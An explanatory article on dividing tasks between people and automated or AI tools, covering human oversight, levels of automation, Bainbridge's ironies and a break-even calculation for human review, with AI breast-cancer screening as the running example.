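# Human-machine task allocation, human oversight and graceful degradation in AI tools

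## What is being divided between people and machines

Task allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does and which parts a machine does. It is closely tied to human oversight and graceful degradation. Human oversight is a person's ability to watch, understand, correct and stop an automated system. Graceful degradation means designing systems to lose functions in planned steps when parts fail. Engineers and psychologists began studying these questions soon after the Second World War, at first mainly for physical work such as flying an aircraft or running a plant. AI has widened the range of work that can be divided, because machines now do things that used to need a trained person from beginning to end.

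Reading screening mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms, is one task being divided between people and machines. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Software companies offer AI tools to help. Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for EDITH, a trial of such tools, and will invite nearly 700,000 women, The Cancer Letter reported in *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

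### The steps of a decision

Automation researchers commonly split a decision into four steps: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. A machine can take over one step and leave the next to a person. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, a history of the field by people who built it, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) describe the degree of automation as higher when the machine has more authority (a higher level of automation) or takes over later steps.

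The German screening programme includes all four steps. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 of its sites. Staff gather the information by taking four images, two of each breast. Two radiologists then interpret the images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference to choose whether to recall the woman. The action is the recall, with ultrasound, further images or other tests. For every 1,000 women screened, the programme sent about 118 cases to conference, recalled 42 women, took biopsies from 10 and found cancer in 6.

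The AI tool in this study, Vara MG, was used in the interpreting step. It tagged as "normal" the 57 percent of examinations that its model scored as highly unsuspicious. The model scored another 1.5 percent as highly suspicious. For these, the radiologist read the images first, and an alert marking the suspect region appeared only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. The remaining examinations, about two fifths, got no label.

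People therefore kept the formal power to decide. But about 88 in 100 examinations never reached a conference, so for most women the interpretation was the decision, and anything that influenced it influenced the outcome. Decision authority (the power to settle what is done, rather than advise on it) can shift towards a machine this way without anyone assigning it.

### Four roles for a person

At any step, a person can have one of four relationships to a machine. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is a quick way to tell the four apart.

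A radiologist who reads without the tool is the sole decider, and there is no result without their reading. A decider with machine advice is in the same position but also has a second opinion. The German tool's reserve alert is a clear example of advice, because it comes after the radiologist has formed a view. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 reserve alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

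An approver starts from the machine's proposal, and nothing happens until they agree to it. People call this arrangement a human in the loop. The "normal" tag comes close to it, since radiologists must still read the images but see the tag in the worklist before they start. The median reading took 16 seconds for examinations with the tag, 30 seconds for those with no label and 99 seconds for those that the model scored as highly suspicious. Easier images would account for some of that difference and trust in the tag perhaps for some more, but reading times alone don't show how much each contributes.

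When the person is a supervisor, the default is reversed, and the machine's action stands unless the person steps in. This is called having a human on the loop. The idea goes back to a 1978 model by Sheridan and Verplank, in which an operator controls a physical process through a computer. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in mammography, used a limited form of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. Radiologists still read the images, with the tool's advice available, but the software determined how many of them read each examination. The roles therefore apply to steps rather than whole systems, and a radiologist using a single tool can fill two or three of them in one morning.

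Such designs can work well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in MASAI, a trial of 105,915 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and reduced reading work by 44.2 percent. The same review covers ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04). AI alone had a ratio of 0.98, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

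A mammography tool produces one output per examination, which a person can check against the images. AI agents carry out a task through many actions of their own, so oversight now has to cover long chains of actions as well as single outputs. The time horizon is one measure of how long a task an agent can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

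### Two kinds of error

Whoever decides can make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is a failure to find a real problem, and a false alarm (false positive) is a report of a problem that is not there. The usual measures are sensitivity, the share of real problems the decider finds, and specificity, the share of sound cases the decider clears.

False alarms are easy to count in screening. The German programme recalled 42 women in 1,000 and found cancer in 6, so about 36 had further tests that found no cancer. Misses are harder to count, because nobody looks again at a woman whose images seemed normal. They come to light, if at all, as interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds. German screening between 2011 and 2016 found only some 70 to 72 percent of cancers, even with two readers, though some of the rest will have grown after the images were taken. *European Cancer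 Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in MASAI the group with AI support had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant, and that specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. A reader hears about false alarms soon and about misses late or never, which makes it hard to learn from experience how far to trust a tool when it rates images as normal.

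Any decider can miss less by lowering the threshold for what counts as suspicious, but this causes more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose automated checker has just gone down and whose staff are out of practice. In the model, staff detect 21.5 percent of errors if they allow false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, and 50.6 percent if they allow 20 percent. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires better information or better judgement, and AI advice can help with this. In one reader study that *ESR Essentials* cites, a tool raised sensitivity from 83 to 86 percent and specificity from 77 to 79 percent.

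A person who checks a machine can make the same two errors, either missing the machine's mistake or replacing a correct output with a wrong one, which is a false override. In the German data, 8,032 examinations in the AI group went to conference despite a "normal" tag. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer, so people caught 20 of the tool's errors. The other 1,885 recalls overrode a tag that was, as far as anyone found, correct. That makes about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 6 in the AI group as a whole.

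Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a programme in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. Its recall rate was 15 percent below that of reading without AI, compared with 2.5 percent below for the real AI group. Its advantage in cancer detection was 16.7 percent, slightly less than the real group's 17.6 percent. These figures deserve some caution, since radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer and the comparison relies on statistical adjustment for that choice. Even if the figures are exactly right, they don't settle whether finding 20 cancers justifies 1,885 recalls. Deciding which division of the work is better requires a judgement about how much each kind of error harms the women concerned.

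### Three ways for a tool to fail

A tool can report that it is unsure, it can be wrong without any sign, or it can be unavailable.

A tool does the least harm when it reports that it is uncertain, but a person then has to do the work. The two fifths of German examinations without a label are roughly this case. The model's score was neither low enough for a tag nor high enough for an alert, and the radiologist read the images much as they would have without a tool. Designers can build on this by having the machine pass its uncertain cases to a person, which researchers call deferral. Deferral only protects anyone if the machine reports uncertainty on the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

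The 20 cancers behind a "normal" tag are the dangerous sort because nothing distinguished their tags from the other 154,871 in the AI group. The true number may be higher, since the count excludes cancers that both the tool and the radiologists missed. In the control group, the software scored the examinations but showed the radiologists nothing. Radiologists there found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. Perhaps seeing the tag led some radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found. But the counts are small, and radiologists may have chosen the AI viewer for easier examinations, so the difference justifies further study but does not establish that the tag had this effect.

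How serious an outage is depends on what the organisation has done with the time the tool saved. The German sites had two radiologists on every examination anyway and could go back to their ordinary viewer. If a programme had cut its staff to match MASAI's lighter workload, an outage would leave them with about 1.8 times the reading they could handle. Some outages also go unnoticed. Gan and Gan give an example from software development, where code can compile even though the security scanner failed to analyse it. Work then continues, and the absence of warnings looks the same as a clean result.

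### Bainbridge's ironies

The remedy for all of these failures is a person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why that remedy is weaker than it looks. The paper, by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, deals with industrial process plants and to some extent with flight decks.

"Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and wants to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. The first is that designers' own errors are a major source of operating trouble. The second is that the designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves them whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks and often little support for doing them.

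The two most important tasks left to people are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the computer weighs more factors, faster than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

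Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator called to an emergency has no time for this. Something has already gone wrong by then, so the task also needs more skill than usual. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The paper treats this as a sign of how much their skill meant to them, but running the process by hand would also have given them practice.

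Two other points in the paper apply directly to AI tools. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The systems that work best, where people rarely need to step in, may need the largest investment in training, because people no longer get that training from ordinary work.

Not all of this applies to mammography. Unlike an operator steadying a plant, a radiologist does not have to act within seconds. The monitoring problem does apply rather well, since reading examinations with 6 cancers per 1,000 is much like watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge's remark that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts also applies. A radiologist who read only the examinations the tool had not tagged would no longer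 see most of the easy cases.

The paper argues for the ironies from scattered studies, some of them preliminary, and does not test them. Hancock and colleagues report what later became the conventional view, that more automation improves routine performance but worsens the human response when the automation fails, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447. They attribute the worse response to over-reliance and to people remembering less about actions they did not generate themselves. But they also cite a 2010 finding by Wickens and others that more automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failure. When they wrote, it was still uncertain what made the difference, though early hints pointed to displays that people can grasp at a glance, and to training in how the automation works and in expecting it to fail.

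## Methods for dividing a task

The operators Bainbridge described got whatever tasks the designer could not automate. When "Ironies of Automation" appeared, researchers had been looking for a better principle for dividing tasks for more than thirty years.

### Comparing people with machines

Work on methods for dividing tasks between people and machines began with a list of 11 statements in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints the list. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, keeping large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, holding information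 briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. In what researchers call comparison allocation, a designer uses the list to give each function to whichever side does it better.

Fitts and colleagues wrote about "present-day machines", and some entries on their list of human strengths are now out of date. Software now perceives patterns in mammograms well enough to replace one of two radiologists. The list is easy to update, but the generality of its statements is a harder problem. Knowing that people have better judgement does not tell a designer whether a radiologist or a program will misjudge fewer images at a particular clinic. The designer needs data on both under the conditions of the job, and Inagaki quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's view that such data are mostly unavailable. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors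 models for automation design*, cite a 1985 prediction that such data would probably never exist, and think it has held up. Mammography is an exception, because trials such as MASAI have made a direct comparison.

The Fitts list still has defenders. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* describes it as an adequate approximation that captures the most important regularity of automation, and notes that the 1951 report had already identified problems that later became well known as the ironies of automation. Sheridan, drawing on a 1963 argument by Nehemiah Jordan, suggested keeping the facts about what people and machines each do well but no longer treating them as competitors, since they complement each other.

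### Leftover allocation

Many designers don't compare how well people and machines perform each function. Under leftover allocation, they automate every function they can and give people the rest. Under economic allocation, they automate a function only if the machine costs less than hiring someone to do it. Neither method accounts for what sort of job the person ends up with.

*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Eric Johnson's report to NASA on airliner flight decks, describes that job. Pilots "pick up" functions scattered around the cockpit, such as reformatting air traffic instructions to enter them into the flight computer, and dealing with any event the automation can't handle. These functions do not form a coherent role. Pilots also remain responsible for what the automation does, though they sometimes lack the information or means to judge and overrule it.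 Johnson calls this the "responsibility-authority double-bind", a term from a 1985 paper by David Woods.

The tasks left to people are rarely separate from the automated ones. Kitchen Soap (2013), an engineering blog, points out that people working with other people can go at their own pace, but people working with computers have to keep up with the computer's pace.

The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how hard it can be to say whether an allocation gave the computer too much or too little to do. An air traffic controller told the pilots to fly directly to a waypoint. The chart and the flight computer's database used the same single letter for two waypoints, the pilots selected the wrong one, and the aircraft followed the wrong path into mountains. Eric Johnson suggests that part of the problem was that the computer managed the flight path while the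 pilots still had to check it against the terrain. Inagaki looks instead at the last moments, when the ground warning sounded and the pilots applied maximum thrust but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. A mechanism that retracted them automatically could have prevented the crash. The accident therefore gives reasons both to involve pilots more closely in navigation and to automate more of the escape.

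### Ten levels of automation

The methods so far give each function entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation that cover the range in between. The following paraphrase is based on Eric Johnson's version, which is close to the original wording, and includes the test of what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
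|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision that the person has already made | Nothing happens |
| 2–3 | Works out the options; at level 3 it also suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
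| 7 | Does the whole job, then tells the person what it did | The job is already complete |
| 8–9 | Does the whole job and tells the person only on request (8) or if it decides to (9) | The person may never know |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | The person may never know |

For oversight, the most important boundary is between level 5, where a human is in the loop, and level 6, where a human is on the loop. Inagaki notes that level 6 already breaks a principle held by many aviation researchers, that a person should always have final authority.

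The protection level 6 offers depends on how much time the person has to stop the action. The 1978 wording gives them plenty of time, but Sheridan's simplified 1992 version gives them only a restricted time. If the person needs ten seconds to understand a proposal but has only two, level 6 works much like level 7, where they learn about the action afterwards and can at best repair the damage.

Inagaki gives examples of these levels. The collision-avoidance system on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend but cannot move the aircraft, so it is at level 4. A system on some combat aircraft is at level 6 because it warns of an approaching collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't react. The Aegis naval defence system has one mode in which an operator must press the fire button. It also has a mode that defends the ship automatically, because an attack may not leave enough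 time for a person to act.

Practitioners have had mixed results with levels of automation. The engineering association SAE adopted a version for driving automation. But Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report in which several airlines gave up on rigid levels. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked in a single order from less to more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

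### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave each of the four steps of a decision its own level of automation, so that a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. A committee of the US National Research Council took this approach to air traffic control. It concluded that machines could and should do most of the information gathering and analysis, but that human controllers should make the decisions, apart from some decision aids then under development. Pilots carried out the decisions and left much of that work to their autopilots.

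In the model's design procedure, the designer first sorts the functions into the four stages and picks a provisional level of automation for each. The designer then considers how those levels would affect the people involved, using the primary criteria of workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency (checking a reliable machine too little) and loss of skill. After adjusting the levels, the designer applies secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. The designer repeats the process if necessary.

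The German mammography programme can serve as a worked example with two profiles. The first describes the programme as Eisemann and colleagues observed it, and the second describes a version they modelled, in which nobody reads the examinations that the tool tags as normal. The levels are approximate because Sheridan and Verplank designed their scale to describe how actions are chosen, and it fits interpretation less well.

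| Stage | Radiologists read everything | Nobody reads tagged examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff take the images (level 1) | The same |
| Interpreting | The tool offers an opinion on some examinations, and radiologists read them all (about level 4) | The tool alone interprets the 57 percent that it tags (level 7 or higher); radiologists read the rest |
| Choosing | Radiologists decide whom to send to conference, and the conference decides whom to recall (level 1) | The tool in effect rules out recall for tagged examinations (level 7 or higher); people decide the rest |
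| Acting | Staff carry out recalls and tests (level 1) | The same |

The second profile is better for workload. If the median reading times are representative, tagged examinations take up about two fifths of radiologists' reading time, and the programme would save all of that time.

The first profile is better for situation awareness. If a new X-ray machine caused the tool to miss a certain kind of tumour, radiologists who still read the tagged images might notice, but in the second profile nobody would read those images. The first profile also gives radiologists more practice, since the second would take away more than half of the examinations they read.

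A radiologist who sees a "normal" tag before reading an image may become complacent and look less carefully. Only the first profile has this weakness, but the second avoids it by removing the radiologist, so it also loses whatever the radiologist would have caught.

The second profile has mixed results on the secondary criteria. It would delay diagnosis for about one in 7,700 tagged women, those whose cancers radiologists found despite the tag, but it would spare many more women a needless recall. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend a high level of decision automation for low-risk functions and a low level for high-risk ones. A function with a small chance of a very serious error could fit either category. The procedure makes the designer consider easily forgotten factors, such as the radiologists' practice, but it has no rule for weighing them against each other.

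### Performance when the automation fails

The primary criteria are only useful if designers can predict how people will respond to each level of automation. The best-known study of these responses is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

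More automation tended to go with better routine performance (average correlation 0.51) but worse performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It also tended to go with lower situation awareness (−0.29) and lower self-rated workload (−0.24), although results for both conflicted across individual experiments. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

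The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where more automation meant moving from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues think this is because people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and are better prepared to take over. They advise designers to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and acting if their ability to take over is a serious concern. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is unreliable because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

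*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment in which a computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation.

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that these results do not carry over to complex workplaces. They examined the other four experiments and one of their own, and saw little evidence of the predicted effects. In their own experiment, licensed operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Automating more of the procedures made no significant difference to routine performance or workload. It improved situation awareness, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

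The argument continued in the journal *Human Factors*. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect directly in a simulator study with expert operators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited the conclusions the study could support. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

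There is little evidence from professionals on the point in dispute. Of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning first compared, only one, with air traffic controllers, reported a result for people taking back the main task after a breakdown. It found no significant effect, but it may have been too small to detect one. The lumberjack effect has reasonable support for novices doing laboratory tasks, but it is still unclear whether it applies to trained staff in their own workplace.

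A 2018 special issue of another journal covered the broader question of whether levels of automation are worth keeping. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote the lead paper. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some criticisms the paper discusses, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber accepted that experiments often gave inconsistent results, but wanted to refine the levels because they are handy and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that 65 years of unreliable predictions suggest a faulty concept, and that researchers can reject a theory without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended stages and levels as a model of trade-offs that designers can simplify or elaborate.

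Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument if levels are meant to predict how people will perform, but their evidence matters less if levels are meant to describe a design. The German programme's profiles do not predict performance, but they clearly show that the second version assigns the tool a decision as well as an interpretation.

### Objections to dividing the work into slices

Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a deeper objection in 2002, arguing that automation changes the work that remains. Methods of this kind assume that a designer can give one part of the work to a machine and leave the other parts unchanged. Parasuraman and colleagues had accepted part of this objection, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". However, a table of stages and levels does not describe the new activity.

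The vertical navigation button on a Boeing 747-400 shows how automation can create new work. After a pilot presses it, the system may adjust the aircraft's pitch to hold a speed or an altitude, depending on the aircraft's position and air traffic control clearance. It can switch between these modes without a command. The pilot does less flying by hand, but now has to work out what the system is doing and what it will do next. Eric Johnson cites a 1989 study which found that advanced flight deck automation had increased pilots' workload. The "normal" tag in mammography also creates new work, since radiologists have to decide how far to trust it.

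In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that existing approaches all rely on levels of autonomy to decide who gets which task. They propose coactive design, which starts from interdependence, or what people and machines need from each other to do their parts. The German tool's reserve alert fits this idea well because it comes after the radiologist's first reading and so cannot influence it. A level of automation doesn't record that order.

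Another objection is that levels make it look as if a person must lose whatever control the machine gains. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that high automation and high human control can coexist. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while its owner decides what to photograph and when. If Shneiderman is right, designers should ask which decisions a person needs to control before they ask how much to automate.

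Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply these ideas to research teams that include AI. Their scheme lists each activity, who performs it, and who has authority over the related decisions. The powers to propose, approve, redirect and stop work can each belong to a different party. For example, an AI critic may find a flaw in a research plan but have no power to halt the work. In AutoResearchClaw, a system that automates research, AI agents run the process and a human researcher decides whether it continues past certain checkpoints.

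Zheng and colleagues also distinguish formal authority from influence. A person or system that selects the evidence or options can influence a decision without having the authority to make it. MASAI's software had such influence because it chose between one reader and two, which affected the chance that somebody would spot a cancer. A designer who filled in the four stages for a single reading would miss this influence.

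### Shifting work as conditions change

A division that works well in the morning may not work at the end of a long shift, because people get tired. Time pressure may also leave them unable to do a task they usually do better than a machine. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fix its type and level in advance. Airline crews already vary the division during a flight. According to Inagaki, they usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, may give vertical navigation to the automation during the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the landing.

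Adaptive allocation shifts tasks between human and machine according to a rule. The idea came from a 1974 project at the University of Illinois, where researchers working on AI for cockpits found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. They concluded that many tasks did not need to be permanently assigned to one or the other, since either could do them acceptably. Inagaki counts a shift as adaptive only if it follows from criteria such as workload, performance or a change in the surroundings. If a pilot has to fly by hand because the controller has assigned a runway without equipment for automatic landing, the change in allocation is not adaptive.

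The rule needs a trigger, and the simplest is a critical event, such as an attack on a ship. Events are comparatively easy to detect, but the same event may overwhelm one operator and hardly trouble another. A system can instead measure the operator's state through performance, heart rate or pupil size. This accounts better for differences between people, but the measurement may come too late to help, and not everyone likes being monitored by sensors all day. A system can also use a model to predict when the operator will have too much to do. This lets it act early if the model is good, but good models of people at work are hard to build.

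In adaptive allocation, either the computer or the operator also has to decide when to reassign tasks. If the computer decides, it may be wrong, so the operator has to monitor it as well as do the original work. If the operator decides, they have to do so when they are busiest. William Rouse, one of the originators of the approach, observed that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

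Inagaki reviews evidence for and against letting people decide when to automate a task. In a 1991 study by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose whether to automate a tracking task. A 1993 study found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the switch. But other experiments found that leaving the switch to people could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, and that tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to use it.

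No single level of automation was best in a computer simulation of a nuclear plant emergency either, where the task was to close off a pipe after a steam generator tube had ruptured. Level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator stops it, had the shortest expected time, while Level 7, where it acts and then reports, put the least mental load on the operator.

The time available helps explain these results. If an engine fails during takeoff, pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, assess the situation, decide whether to stop, and begin braking. They have no time to work out who should make the decision, so the designer has to settle that in advance. A mammography programme could also use adaptive allocation, for example by leaving tagged examinations unread whenever the queue gets too long. But a queue builds up over days, so a head radiologist would have time to make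 that choice and to consider whether a woman's chance of a second look should depend on how busy the clinic is.

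## When a human check improves a decision

In the German screening programme, radiologists found a few cancers among the examinations tagged as normal, but they also made many needless recalls. Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on a few quantities, and a short calculation shows how they trade off.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a machine decides many similar cases and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Each error causes harm *H*, measured in money or any other single unit. Without a reviewer, the expected loss per case is *e*·*H*.

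Now add a person who reviews every case at a cost of *r*, which covers their time and any delay. They correct a share *d* of the machine's errors (the catch rate). They also make false overrides on a share *f* of its correct outputs, and each one costs *F*. The expected loss per case becomes:

r + e·(1 − d)·H + (1 − e)·f·F

The middle term is the harm from errors the reviewer misses, and the last term is the harm the reviewer adds. Review pays when this total is less than e·H, which simplifies to:

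**e·d·H > r + (1 − e)·f·F**

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. Dividing the right side by e·H gives the break-even catch rate, the lowest rate at which review is worthwhile.

Suppose a machine errs in 2 percent of cases, and each error costs 5,000. A review costs 10, and the reviewer wrongly overrides 1 percent of correct outputs, which costs 500 each time. Review then costs 10 + 4.9 = 14.9 per case, while catching every error would save 100 per case. The break-even catch rate is therefore 14.9 percent, so even a fairly inattentive reviewer is worth paying. The table uses other invented values but keeps the review cost r at 10 and the wrong-override cost F at 500.

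| Error rate (e) | Harm per error (H) | False override rate (f) | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 1% | 14.9% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 10% | 59% |
| 2% | 200 | 1% | None is high enough |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | 1% | None is high enough |
| 0.2% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.75% |

The fourth row shows what happens when a machine improves. Its errors now cost only 10 per case in total, the same as the review costs before any overrides. With these costs, review is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.3 percent, even if the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer of the same ability now has less harm to prevent but just as many correct outputs to wrongly override. Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

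In the last row the machine is just as accurate, but an error costs a million, so a reviewer who catches one error in a hundred is worth paying. Neither a low error rate nor a low catch rate is therefore enough to justify dropping a check. But this reviewer leaves 99 percent of the harm in place, or about 1,980 per case, so a system can still be far too dangerous to use even when the check is well worth its cost.

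The third row shows the effect of reversibility. If someone can undo an error, H is only the cost of undoing it plus any harm in the meantime. Here H is 200, and letting the machine act and repairing its mistakes is cheaper than approving each action beforehand. If nobody can undo the error, the check has to come before the action. Reversibility also matters for false overrides. A needless recall usually ends with a clear result after some worry, but a needless operation is permanent.

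Organisations rarely know e or d, since they don't know how many errors their reviewers miss. But to apply the condition they need only the product e·d, which is the number of errors caught per case reviewed. In the German data this was 20 in 154,891 tagged examinations. Each cancer caught therefore required two radiologists to read about 7,700 examinations, or about 69 hours of work at the median of 16 seconds a reading. It also required about 400 consensus conferences and 94 needless recalls. Reading the tagged examinations is worthwhile if the benefit of finding one cancer sooner outweighs the reading time, conferences and recalls.

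### What the condition leaves out

H is an average, so it can be the same for very different patterns of loss. If a tool's errors nearly always cost 100 but one error in 10,000 costs 49 million, the average is about 5,000, as in the first row of the table. An organisation that a loss of 49 million would bankrupt has good reason to treat this tool differently. But its records would most likely contain only the small errors, so it would estimate H at 100 and conclude that review was a waste of money. Very low error rates are hard to establish for a similar reason. A tool that makes no mistakes in 1,000 test cases could still have a true error rate of about 0.3 percent.

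The condition also treats each case as separate, although one fault can affect thousands of cases. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million on 1 August 2012, after it deployed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The loss took place in the 45 minutes before staff halted the software. Staff could have prevented nearly all of it by spotting the pattern in the first minute, whereas approving orders one at a time would have been far too slow. When errors share a cause, catching one early is worth far more than H, and checking a few cases quickly may be better than checking all of them carefully.

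A check can also change how many errors occur. People who file false insurance claims may file more once they learn that nobody reads them, so removing the reviewer can raise e. This deterrent effect is easy to overlook because reviewers' records only cover the period when someone was checking claims.

Finally, reviews show how often the machine goes wrong and on what kind of case, and its developers can use the corrections to improve it. If the German programme stopped reading tagged examinations, it would learn about the tool's misses only from cancers that turned up later. An organisation below the break-even point might reasonably keep reviewing a sample of cases to find out whether it is still below that point.

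### Separating failure from harm

Srivastava and Sah propose a broader formula, in which the expected loss is the product of three factors:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure becomes harm × average severity of the harm

The middle factor depends on the level of automation. For a reviewer who checks every case, the three factors correspond to e, 1 − d and H. But the middle factor also covers protections other than reviewing individual cases, such as a switch that stops the whole system. Under certain assumptions, the middle factor equals the probability that a wrong output is carried out. This is useful to designers, who can measure how quickly staff notice a fault and how long they take to stop the system.

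The level of automation in this framework is the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. Because the highest score counts, letting someone approve decisions doesn't lower the level if they have no way to notice a bad one. Srivastava and Sah look for the level that minimises the combined cost of automation, oversight and expected loss. The best level falls as failures become more likely or more severe, which agrees with the break-even condition.

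The important difference is that the framework counts harm only when the machine fails, so it has no term for false overrides. If f is zero, the break-even condition shrinks to e·d·H > r, and oversight can take more resources than it is worth but can never make a decision worse. This calculation would leave out the 1,885 needless recalls in Germany.

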